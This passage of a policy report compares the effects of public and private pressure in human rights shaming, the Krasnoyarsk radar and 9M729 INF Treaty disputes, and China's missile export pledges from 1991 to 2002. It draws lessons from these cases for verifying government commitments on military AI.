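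In Myrick and Weinstein's account, the campaign seems to have worked mainly by influencing the US government itself. American officials often have other interests to protect in their dealings with a repressive government, and these had kept them from pressing for the prisoners. The campaign helped officials who wanted to act to overcome that resistance, and the US government could then negotiate in private and offer specific inducements. Myrick and Weinstein's interviews with US officials and analysis of media coverage gave little support to two other explanations, that the campaign damaged the reputations of the governments holding the women and that it prompted other foreign actors to press those governments.

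This gives a reason for the assumption in the worked example above that going public makes the challenger more likely to use its leverage. A campaign can have that effect even if the target government does not mind the criticism. For the same reason, the twenty cases cannot show what publicity would have achieved without private talks and inducements. Gruffydd-Jones's data have the opposite limitation, since diplomats may have pleaded privately for some of the prisoners who received no publicity. So neither study compares private pressure alone with public pressure alone.

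### Friends and rivals as critics

The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review lets researchers compare how states respond to different critics. Every few years, other governments review each member state's human rights record and recommend improvements. The state must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. States accepted 96 percent of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for almost nothing, but only 56 percent of those that demanded a change in behaviour.

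They then asked whether a state responds differently to similar recommendations from friendly and unfriendly governments, measuring friendliness by how similarly two states vote in the UN General Assembly. When the critic was one standard deviation closer to the state under review, acceptance rose by six percentage points, and by eight for the most demanding recommendations. States were also five or six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government that supplied them with arms. The results for foreign aid were inconsistent, and military alliances mattered only when the analysis left out voting similarity.

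The critic's own human rights record also mattered. States were about four percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation for each point by which the critic's score for protecting people from state violence exceeded their own. This result is the closest these studies come to measuring moral authority. The effect is modest, but it remains after Terman and Voeten account for how friendly the two governments are. They judge that strategic ties matter at least as much.

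States often fail to carry out the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, the non-profit organisation that collected the data, calculated that after two and a half years states had at least partly implemented 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19 percent of those they had not. That gap may exist because states accept what they already intend to do, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Friendly governments may also make easier requests in ways that a three-level scale of severity does not capture. States under review have good reason to invite these governments to speak, and some of the resulting recommendations may be prearranged.

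Friendly governments are gentler critics, though they do not always hold back. Military allies made 1,454 of the most demanding recommendations, and arms suppliers made 339. Drawing on cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies, Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that governments condemn rivals to gain an advantage, whether or not they care about the rule, so the target can easily dismiss the criticism. Criticising a friend puts a valuable relationship at risk, so the target has reason to take it seriously. Public criticism is therefore most common where it is least likely to help, as she explains in UChicago News' *When does shaming work*.

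### Reactions at home

A government's own citizens may also resent foreign criticism. Terman finds that such criticism increases nationalist feeling and hostility towards human rights advocacy, so leaders gain support by resisting it and lose support by giving in. In an essay for Public Seminar, she describes a 2014 proposal by the US senator Ted Cruz to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy's street in Beijing be called "Snowden Street", after Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets. Neither proposal gave the other government a reason to change its conduct.

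Drawing on studies that include his own earlier research, Gruffydd-Jones argues that Chinese leaders can use foreign pressure over human rights to rally the public behind more repressive policies. He also cites Drury and Li, who found that American threats of economic sanctions in the 1990s made the Chinese government less likely to release prisoners or sign human rights agreements. They argued that because the Chinese public knew about the threats, even a small concession would have looked like surrender.

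Protests can also turn an ordinary case into a political one. When China sentenced Akmal Shaikh, a British man, to death for smuggling heroin, British diplomats protested. The scholar Cohen, whom Gruffydd-Jones cites, argues that the Chinese Communist Party then became determined to show it could resist foreign pressure. It ordered the court not to carry out a psychiatric evaluation, which would have been normal practice and might have prevented the execution. Some governments have reportedly asked to negotiate over prisoners in secret because a public outcry would leave them unable to give way.

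It is less clear that domestic opinion is the main obstacle. In the Chinese prisoner data, resistance after sentencing seemed to have more to do with showing strength to foreign audiences than to Chinese citizens. If so, a challenger cannot spare the target government a loss of face just by keeping its complaint out of that country's newspapers, because other governments would still see the target give in.

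Surveys can show that criticism makes people angry, but not that their anger decides what the government does. In *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights*, Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015) draw on their review of the research to advise critics to work out in advance where a government is vulnerable and how it will respond, and to coordinate with people inside the country.

### Applying the findings to AI commitments

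The success rates for prisoners are probably a poor guide to AI. A release is visible, usually a small concession and more or less final. If the government arrests the same person again, her family will know. Keeping humans involved in military decisions is a bigger concession, and a government has to keep that promise every day, where outsiders can't see whether it does. It could satisfy its critics one month and return to its old practice the next.

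Political terror is a closer comparison in some ways, because it is also continuing conduct that is partly hidden and that leaders may find useful. Public criticism had its worst results on political terror. A government criticized over AI might respond as Abacha did with his elections. If accused of letting machines make military decisions, it could publish a new policy on human control while its officers went on approving the machines' recommendations within seconds. Critics would need to ask for evidence of how officers actually worked, which a new policy document would not provide.

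The findings about critics seem more likely to carry over, since they depend on how governments interpret one another's motives. Suspicion that a rival is acting for its own advantage should be stronger in military AI, where the rival does gain from the other side's restraint. The Chinese diplomat who doubts the new American command might therefore do better if a government friendly to the United States raised the matter. For the same reason, an American official with doubts about China's army might look for a critic that China regards as a partner. But those friendly governments would risk relationships they value, perhaps over conduct they could not confirm.

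The evidence on timing gives a weaker reason to raise a concern early, before a government has announced a deployment or publicly defended it. The difference between detainees and sentenced prisoners may come partly from selection, but a diplomat loses little by asking early and in private.

AI commitments are often reciprocal, a feature with no good equivalent in human rights research. A government cannot sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, but China could respond to an American breach of the Shenzhen understanding by relaxing its own restraint. That option gives China leverage that Amnesty never had, but using it could leave neither government keeping the promise.

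## Two arms-treaty disputes with Moscow: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

The United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and pressed it for six years, in private and in public. It then withdrew, freeing itself from the treaty's limits too, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. In the 1980s American officials had used much the same methods against the Soviet Union over a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. That dispute also lasted about six years, but the Soviet government admitted the breach and dismantled the station.

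### A radar in the wrong place

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty wanted to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. A missile defence needs large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty restricted where they could go. Article VI(b) required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and "oriented outward" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). An outward-facing radar on the border can warn of an attack, but one deep inside the country can also help direct interceptors.

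The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that the Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres inside the Soviet border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, including intercontinental missile fields. Soviet engineers began building it in about 1979. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and by the middle of that year US officials were asking the Soviet government to dismantle it.

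American officials raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up under the ABM Treaty to handle compliance questions. Its delegates met in private, so either side could ask about suspicious activity without publicly accusing the other, and the other could explain itself or quietly stop. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, reported, citing a secret document, that American officials had used the commission to ask for a halt to construction.

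The purely private stage was short. From 1984 the Reagan administration listed the radar in public reports on Soviet compliance, while its diplomats kept complaining in the commission and elsewhere. Soviet officials said the station was for tracking objects in space and for scientific research. They also accused the United States of the same offence for putting a new radar into service at Thule in Greenland and building another at Fylingdales in England, both outside its national territory. The Americans answered that they were only modernising existing radars. The treaty applied to radars deployed "in the future", so the Soviet charge depended on whether replacing an old radar with a new type counted as a new deployment, which was at least arguable.

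In September 1987 the Soviet authorities let a group of US members of Congress tour the site, though foreigners almost never saw secret Soviet installations. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour may have been a tacit admission of a mistake. Soviet leaders were certainly looking for a way out of the dispute by then. On 21 November six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an internal memo, preserved by George Washington University as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They did not argue in it that the radar was legal. They recalled their standing offer to mothball Krasnoyarsk if the Americans mothballed Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw for ten years from the ABM Treaty, which stood in the way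 of Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

The US government refused to trade. At a review of the treaty in Geneva in August 1988, it declared that no new agreement on strategic weapons or missile defence was possible while the radar stood. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) adds that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough. In the same statement, the government threatened to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle the other side to abandon the treaty.

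A few weeks later the US secretary of state, George Shultz, privately discussed with Shevardnadze how the Soviet Union could comply without too much embarrassment. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a secret memo to Shultz, Nitze and Timbie listed what the Soviets would have to destroy: the transmitting and receiving antennas and the two buildings that held them. The Soviets could keep the power supply and other structures and use the site for something else. The two governments could also issue a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. The Americans were strict about what had to be destroyed but left the Soviets a good deal of freedom in how to present it.

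The Soviet leaders still would not accept that in 1988. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans were determined to make the Soviets admit a major violation, and that the Soviets were just as determined not to (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In October the Soviet Union stopped construction and offered to turn the station into a space research centre (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Reagan administration had insisted on demolition, and so did the George H. W. Bush administration, which took office in January 1989.

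The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised in a letter to Bush in September 1989 to dismantle the station without conditions. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". So the Soviet government conceded privately, then chose when and how to confess publicly. American officials saw the first signs of demolition in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

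### A missile that seemed to obey the rules

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty, and its inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled.

The American case against Russia depends on combining two kinds of flight test, as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explained in 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither kind of test alone would have given an observer reason to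 object. Together, Coats said, they gave Russia a missile that could travel on a truck and reach much of Europe.

Russia has always denied that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and the United States never published its evidence. *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* (Topychkanov, Kile and Davis) points out that the end of inspections made both sides' charges hard to evaluate. But the Dutch government said in November 2018 that it had independently confirmed the violation.

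American intelligence took years to work out what Russia was testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives the fullest chronology. Russia began testing the 9M729 in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and informed the NATO allies in January 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet at first to protect New START, which needed the Senate's approval. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, testified that the government did not know until late in the tests that the missile was ground-launched. Her explanation fits what Coats later said about how Russia ran the tests, but it does not rule out the senators' suspicion.

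Russian officials replied privately that they had investigated the matter and considered it closed. In July 2014 the State Department publicly charged Russia with violating the treaty, but it did not name the missile or give evidence, perhaps to protect its intelligence sources. Obama wrote to Putin at the same time to propose talks. Russian officials complained that the Americans had offered no details, which was true of the public charge, and continued to deny the violation.

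Russia also made three charges against the United States, two of which were weak. One concerned the old rocket stages that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests, which the treaty explicitly permitted. Another compared armed drones to cruise missiles, but drones, unlike cruise missiles, return to base and fly again. The third concerned American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers share parts with the ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. US officials said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk, but outsiders could not see the difference. The Congressional Research Service thought it might help politically if the United States did more to reassure Russia.

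The two governments had not used the INF Treaty's own private channel, the Special Verification Commission, since 2003. They convened it in November 2016 and December 2017, without result. By the end of 2018 American officials had raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). They had also given the Russians the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that made the missile.

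It is hard to say whether the public charge affected Russia's programme. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposure was holding it back, since Russia had still not deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. Coats says the flight tests finished only in 2015, so Russia may not have been ready to deploy sooner.

Naming the missile had a clearer effect. *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that Christopher Ford, a White House official, identified it as the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed, after denying it for more than four years. But Russia kept the missile, and its officials now said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. The next month the Trump administration announced economic measures against the companies involved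 and began research on an American missile of the same range, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested the missile.

The allies were slow to accuse Russia of violating the treaty. At their 2014 and 2016 summits, NATO leaders only called on it to comply. In July 2018 they called a violation "the most plausible assessment". On 20 October Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which seems to have surprised the allies. Several of them, led by Germany, wanted one more attempt at diplomacy and got a 60-day delay. In return, on 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers formally endorsed the finding that Russia was in material breach, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018).

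At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused because an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly, and they insisted that Russia destroy it. Eight days later, Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile container. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Topychkanov and Davis say in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that it is unclear whether the missile was inside the container.

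Both governments announced on 2 February that they were suspending the treaty, and it lapsed on 2 August. Russia then offered not to deploy missiles of the banned type in any region where the United States had none. NATO dismissed the offer because it held that Russia had already deployed them, although France thought the offer worth discussing. On 18 August, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

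### Why the results differed

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First private complaint | By mid-1983 | May 2013 |
| First official public charge | 1984 | July 2014; missile named in November 2017 |
| Stage of the project at the first complaint | Under construction | In flight tests for about five years |
| What outsiders could see | A very large building far from the border | Tests that each seemed legal |
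| Allies | No formal part in a two-party treaty | Full endorsement only in December 2018 |
| What the US held back or threatened | New arms agreements | Little before 2017; then economic measures and withdrawal |
| Leaders in Moscow | Three during the dispute | Putin throughout |
| Result | Admission and demolition | Denial and the end of the treaty |

The Krasnoyarsk radar was 30 storeys high, and where it stood was enough to make it a violation. Soviet officials could dispute its purpose but not its location, and anyone with a satellite could check whether they had pulled it down. The dispute over the 9M729 missile was about its range, which nobody can tell by looking at it. Even if the Russians had been telling the truth in 2019, they could not have proved it by putting the missile on show, and the Shenzhen understanding has the same problem.

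The length of the private stage does not explain much of the difference in outcome. In both disputes the Americans went public after little more than a year of private complaints that had not worked. How far each project had gone may matter more. The Soviets never finished the radar, so giving it up lost them a great deal of money but no working part of their defences. Russia had been testing the missile for about five years when American officials first mentioned it. This gives some support to the idea that early complaints work better, though the Americans could hardly have complained in 2008 about tests that looked legal.

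Allied support came too late to show whether it could change Russia's behavior. Terman and Voeten's findings would suggest that a government on better terms with Russia, perhaps Germany, was a more promising critic than the United States. But most allies depended on American intelligence and were not ready to make the accusation themselves until late 2018. By then Trump had already said that he would leave the treaty, partly because China, which had never joined it, was building the same kind of missile. Russian leaders had no control over what China built, so they could reasonably doubt that destroying the 9M729 would save the treaty. If they did, the ultimatum gave them little reason to comply.

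The biggest difference between the two disputes was probably what Moscow risked by its breach. Soviet leaders wanted an agreement on strategic weapons, and they wanted the United States to stay in the ABM Treaty. The radar threatened both, and the Americans said so repeatedly. In the missile dispute, the United States kept to the INF Treaty for more than five years after its first complaint and often said that the treaty was in its own interest. Both countries also kept implementing New START and met its limits by February 2018. Coats thought that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the INF Treaty while Russia secretly built the missile. If he was right, Russia got what it wanted for as long as the United States kept to the treaty.

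There were also reasons for patience. James Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defence, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, and leaving the treaty would have freed Russia to build the missiles openly. The United States also had no very good threat to make. As early as 2007 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* reports that Russian officers still resented Gorbachev for giving up a short-range missile that fell below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. In the terms of the worked example above, the threatened penalty *s* was small, because Russia did not greatly mind losing the treaty, whose main value to it was the limit on American missiles.

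A change of leaders can also make it less embarrassing to admit a breach. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze took office in 1985, about six years after work on the radar began. Shevardnadze could therefore tell parliament that someone ought to find out who had made the decision, and imply that the military had misled the civilian leadership. Putin had no earlier leader to blame, because he was president in the mid-2000s, when Coats thinks Russia began to develop the missile, and again when the Americans complained.

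Changes in Washington also mattered. Bush kept Reagan's demand unchanged. The Trump administration at first also repeated Obama's demand that Russia return to compliance, but within two years Trump had decided to leave the INF Treaty.

### Reform or pressure

Another reading of the Krasnoyarsk case is that American pressure had little to do with the result, and the Soviet Union gave up the radar because Gorbachev was changing its foreign policy anyway. Shevardnadze's *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (October 1989) is good evidence for this, because it also condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although Soviet troops had already left and no arms agreement depended on the admission. Shevardnadze argued that a country that wanted to be part of the civilised world had to consider how others saw its actions, and noted that more than 100 members of the United Nations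 had condemned the invasion for years. He also treated the radar as a mistake, one that more openness and a stronger parliament might have prevented.

Gorbachev's reforms explain why Moscow admitted the violation better than they explain why it took so long. He had been in power for three and a half years before work on the radar stopped, and it was another year before he promised to demolish it. In that time his government tried to trade the radar for American concessions, then tried to convert it, and gave up each idea only after the Americans refused. If Soviet leaders had only wanted to correct an old mistake, they would not have needed anything in return.

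Shevardnadze explained the delay by saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station and had finally understood it was in the wrong place. He may well have been misled about its purpose. But the memo he signed in November 1987 clearly describes the American complaint that the radar was inside the country and not on its perimeter, and he could have checked that on a map. His government took almost two more years to admit it. He also told parliament that the Americans had first complained a little over four years earlier, which was only as far back as when he and Gorbachev came to office. The first complaints were about six years old.

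He said frankly that the Soviet Union would gain from giving up the radar, because doing so would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms. The Americans had said the radar was blocking both. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that the decision also removed an argument for American missile defences, which it thought he intended. The Reagan administration had cited the radar as a reason to press ahead with them.

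American pressure and Soviet reform probably depended on each other to get the Krasnoyarsk radar demolished. Gorbachev wanted arms agreements more than earlier leaders had, so the American refusal to sign them hurt him more. But he might have had no reason to demolish such an expensive building if nobody had complained about it. An opinion article in Asia Times credits the persistence of Reagan and Bush, which goes too far, since Reagan's government made the same demand of Gorbachev's predecessors and got nothing. The documents do not show what Gorbachev would have done without the pressure, and one case cannot settle how much pressure and reform each contributed.

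Moral authority also played a small part, though here the Soviet government hoped to gain it. Shevardnadze told the deputies who might object that the admission gave their country "the legal and moral right" to demand a clear answer about the radars in Greenland and England. While the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, the Americans could easily dismiss the Soviet complaint about those radars as a diversion, just as they later dismissed Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania.

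A government can maintain a demand until its rival has new leaders, even though it cannot bring about that change itself. The United States did this over Krasnoyarsk through three Soviet leaders and two American presidents, and waiting did fairly little harm because the radar never became operational. Waiting would have done more harm with the 9M729, since Russia had deployed several battalions of the missiles by late 2018. But the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, so a later Russian leader could not return to it.

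## China's promises on missile exports, 1991 to 2002

On 17 November 1991, after talks in Beijing, US Secretary of State James Baker told reporters that China intended to follow an international code on missile exports. No Chinese official joined him and there was no agreed text. The same was largely true when Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on AI 35 years later. Over the next eleven years China put the promise in a letter, then in two joint statements and a public pledge, and finally in a regulation with a list of controlled goods. For much of that time Chinese companies kept helping Pakistan and Iran build missiles.

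The code was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which a group of Western governments had announced in 1987. It is voluntary and has no inspectors. Members agree to refuse almost all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and to control the parts, materials and machinery listed in an annex. China had no say in writing the rules and thought them unfair. In 1991 China's president, Yang Shangkun, complained that "only magistrates are allowed to set fires" (Medeiros 2002, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*). He meant that the United States sold far more weapons than China did and still lectured China about its sales.

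### Assurances without definitions

American officials had already made concessions to China in return for two assurances that turned out to mean little. China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about $3 billion worth of missiles originally designed for nuclear warheads. In September 1988 the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, obtained a private assurance from China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Carlucci did not establish what "intermediate-range" meant. He told Deng that the United States would let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, a business worth $15 million to $30 million a launch, and declared himself "fully satisfied". In December 1989 China's Foreign Ministry said that it had no plans to sell "medium-range" missiles in the region, again without defining the term, and President George H. W. Bush cleared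 three satellites for export.

The missing definition mattered because Chinese companies were by then trying to sell two newer missiles, the M-9 to Syria and the M-11 to Pakistan. The M-9 could fly 600 kilometres, well over the MTCR limit of 300. China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just under the limit. But a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and the Americans calculated that the M-11 would exceed the limit with 500 kilograms.

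In March 1991 an American envoy reported that Chinese leaders had privately agreed to respect the MTCR's limits. A few days later the foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said publicly that China had no obligations under an agreement other countries had made among themselves. A State Department official told Congress that Qian was defending Chinese sovereignty in public while his government gave assurances in private. The official may have been right, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise it publicly disowns.

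In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for sending M-11 technology to Pakistan. It also stopped exports to China of fast computers and of satellites for launch.

### From a press conference to a letter

In private, the Americans offered to lift the sanctions if China committed itself to the MTCR. The Chinese government had other reasons to want Baker's visit to succeed. He was the most senior American to visit publicly since the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and Deng needed foreign trade and technology to revive his economic reforms. Premier Li Peng still refused to make the commitment. Qian agreed in the last hours of the visit, but insisted on the wording that China "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them. Baker later wrote that Qian seemed to be tactfully acknowledging that somebody in China's defence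 industry might cheat.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), a Chinese spokesman then announced only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. The Americans asked for clarification, and the Foreign Ministry said China "intends to abide" by them. The administration wanted this in writing, partly because many members of Congress would not accept another oral promise. Bush met Li at the United Nations on 31 January 1992, and Qian sent Baker a letter the next day. On 22 February the ministry publicly confirmed the commitment, on condition that the United States first lift the sanctions, which it did on 23 March.

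The letter was a stronger assurance than a press conference, but neither government had published it by 1996. Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to cover both the M-9 and the M-11. Years later he acknowledged that the two sides had not agreed on the M-11.

For a while, China's conduct improved. It cancelled the M-9 contract, although Syria had paid a deposit, and it held back the M-11s for most of 1992.

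### Crates in Pakistan

In September 1992 Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The United States had promised China in 1982 that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quantity or quality, and Medeiros judges that the F-16s broke that promise on both counts. American officials justified the sale by citing China's recent purchase of advanced Russian fighters. Bush was also losing an election campaign, and the sale saved some 6,000 jobs in Texas.

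Two months later China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. China denied it. Medeiros thinks the shipment was probably retaliation for the F-16s. It may also have been an ordinary sale, since the Congressional Research Service cites a press report that Pakistan paid $83 million late that year under a 1988 contract.

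On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned 11 Chinese entities, but only for sending missile components. The CIA believed that complete missiles had gone to Pakistan, which would have required harsher penalties, but the State Department found the evidence insufficient. The Chinese government threatened to reconsider its commitment to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

In the same weeks, a public challenge that turned out to be wrong damaged American credibility. The CIA believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China's president, Jiang Zemin, privately told the US ambassador that he had looked into it himself and that there were none aboard. The ambassador advised Washington to believe him, but the White House persisted, and American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks. When American, Chinese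 and Saudi inspectors finally searched it together, they found nothing. The United States neither apologised nor paid compensation. Medeiros reports that some Chinese officials had privately trusted the American information over their own government's investigation, and that the affair disillusioned them.

The Americans soon looked for a way to lift the sanctions. Satellite makers were lobbying against them, and a month after imposing them the White House offered to waive them in return for a firmer commitment. It then approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted some satellites from the ban. This brought the Chinese back to talks in early 1994 but produced no agreement. The talks moved quickly only after mid-1994, when Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on human rights. That autumn the Chinese made their own proposal.

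On 4 October 1994, Qian and the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, signed a joint statement. China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whatever range and payload its maker advertised. The promise settled the argument about the M-11 and was slightly stricter than the MTCR, which allows its members exceptions. In return, the United States lifted the sanctions from 1 November.

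But the new ban applied only to complete missiles, although both rounds of sanctions had been over components and technology. In 1995 Chinese diplomats explained for the first time that their promise to follow the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" had never included the annex. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory at Rawalpindi in Pakistan, and guidance equipment and machine tools to Iran. The factory could produce Pakistan's own version of the M-11, so China could give Pakistan a lasting supply without breaking its promise not to export the missile.

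### A public pledge and a published list

The two governments dealt with technology in a joint statement on South Asia in June 1998. China promised to prevent exports of equipment, materials or technology that could in any way help India or Pakistan build missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. In exchange, Clinton said publicly in China that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. After private American assurances about Taiwan in 1997, China had already stopped selling Iran anti-ship missiles, which the MTCR did not cover.

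The statement did not define which missiles counted as capable of delivering nuclear weapons. Chinese help to Pakistan increased from late 1998, after India's nuclear tests and as China's relations with the United States worsened. In May 1999 NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China broke off talks on arms control for about a year. When the talks resumed, some Chinese officials argued that China had helped only with missiles such as the M-11, which they said could not carry nuclear weapons.

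By then the United States could threaten tougher sanctions, because a public US intelligence report had confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan possessed Chinese M-11 missiles, delivered seven years earlier. Senator Jesse Helms held up the appointments of two State Department officials until the administration acted on the evidence. American negotiators could also warn that the next president, who might be a Republican, would inherit the dispute. Chinese leaders wanted a good start with whoever won, and one Chinese official told Medeiros that there was more pressure for a deal inside China than from the United States.

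On 21 November 2000 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China had no intention of helping any country, in any way, to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these as missiles that could carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, the thresholds used by the MTCR. It also promised export regulations, with licences, checks on the final user and a "catch-all" clause for risky goods not on the control list. The United States waived the sanctions due for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran and agreed to reopen talks on satellite launches.

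China set no date for the regulations. In 2001 the United States accused a Chinese company of sending missile parts to Pakistan. The Chinese government denied it and also argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. That September the George W. Bush administration sanctioned the company and stopped issuing new licences for satellite launches. This time it wanted China to stop the company's sensitive exports, drop the argument about old contracts and set up a system of export controls.

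In August 2002 China issued its missile export regulations. Companies needed a government licence to export anything on an accompanying list of missile-related and dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*).

| Text | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Oral assurance, November 1991 | Reference to an existing code | Whether it covered the M-11; "intends" in place of "will" |
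| Letter, February 1992 | A written promise from a minister | The M-11 again, since the letter was secret |
| Joint statement, October 1994 | A technical test, in a text both sides signed | Components and technology |
| Joint statement, June 1998 | Equipment, materials and technology | Which missiles counted; countries outside South Asia |
| Public pledge, November 2000 | A definition for all countries; a promise of regulations | Existing contracts; the date and the list |
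| Regulations, August 2002 | A published list and a duty to obtain a licence | How strictly officials would enforce it |

In 1992, an American diplomat who complained about a shipment had to argue about what Qian had meant. With the list, a diplomat after 2002 could name the company and the item and ask whether the company had a licence. If it did not, Chinese officials could punish it for breaking Chinese law without admitting that their government had broken a promise to the United States, so they would lose less face by acting on the complaint.

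The Foreign Ministry made the promises, but army-run companies had been among the sellers, and relatives of senior leaders had run some of the largest exporters. Some analysts thought that these companies did not answer to the ministry. Others doubted this excuse, since the Chinese government could control people when it wanted to. In a 1995 policy paper, China named a committee responsible for controlling arms exports, but the committee's offices were in the army's General Staff, which had long favoured selling arms.

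### One promise, several payments

Critics can fairly object that the United States kept easing sanctions in return for the same promise. In 1994 it lifted sanctions to have the M-11 covered by a promise that, according to Baker, had covered the missile since 1992. In 2000 it waived more sanctions for a pledge that used the same range and payload as the 1994 pledge. The law set a two-year term for the sanctions imposed in 1991 and 1993, but the first round lasted nine months and the second fourteen.

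Suppose, using invented figures, that a shipment is worth 10 units to the exporting government and each month of sanctions costs it 1 unit. Two years of sanctions would deter the shipment, but nine months would not. The exporter might even benefit from leaving a gap in each promise, because it could later offer to close the gap in return for something else. There is no evidence that Chinese leaders planned this, and confusion among ministries and companies could have produced the same pattern.

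If the United States had refused ever to lift the sanctions, China would have gained nothing by changing its conduct. The United States could have made relief depend on a period without shipments, or on China publishing its missile export regulations. In 2000 it accepted a promise to publish them, with no date set, and it demanded an actual system of controls only after the next dispute.

On the favourable view, each round achieved something new. Medeiros found almost no Chinese research on controlling missile exports before the Americans began to complain. For years American arms control experts negotiated with Chinese specialists on the United States, who kept bringing up Taiwan. The talks became less confused after China's Foreign Ministry set up an arms control department in 1997. Medeiros's later book, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), credits American diplomacy with a lasting part in changing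 China's behaviour. An Arms Control Association article concludes that the new regulations and lists brought Chinese controls closer to the MTCR's standards.

China's later exports give each side some support. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”*, major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after the pledges that began in the mid-1990s, but smaller transfers continued to do harm. Complete missiles had also become less attractive to sell, because cheap Russian weapons flooded the market after the Cold War and launching satellites earned good money with less political trouble. The satellite business depended heavily on American customers, whom the United States had allowed to use Chinese rockets, so the effect of the market is hard to separate from that of American incentives.

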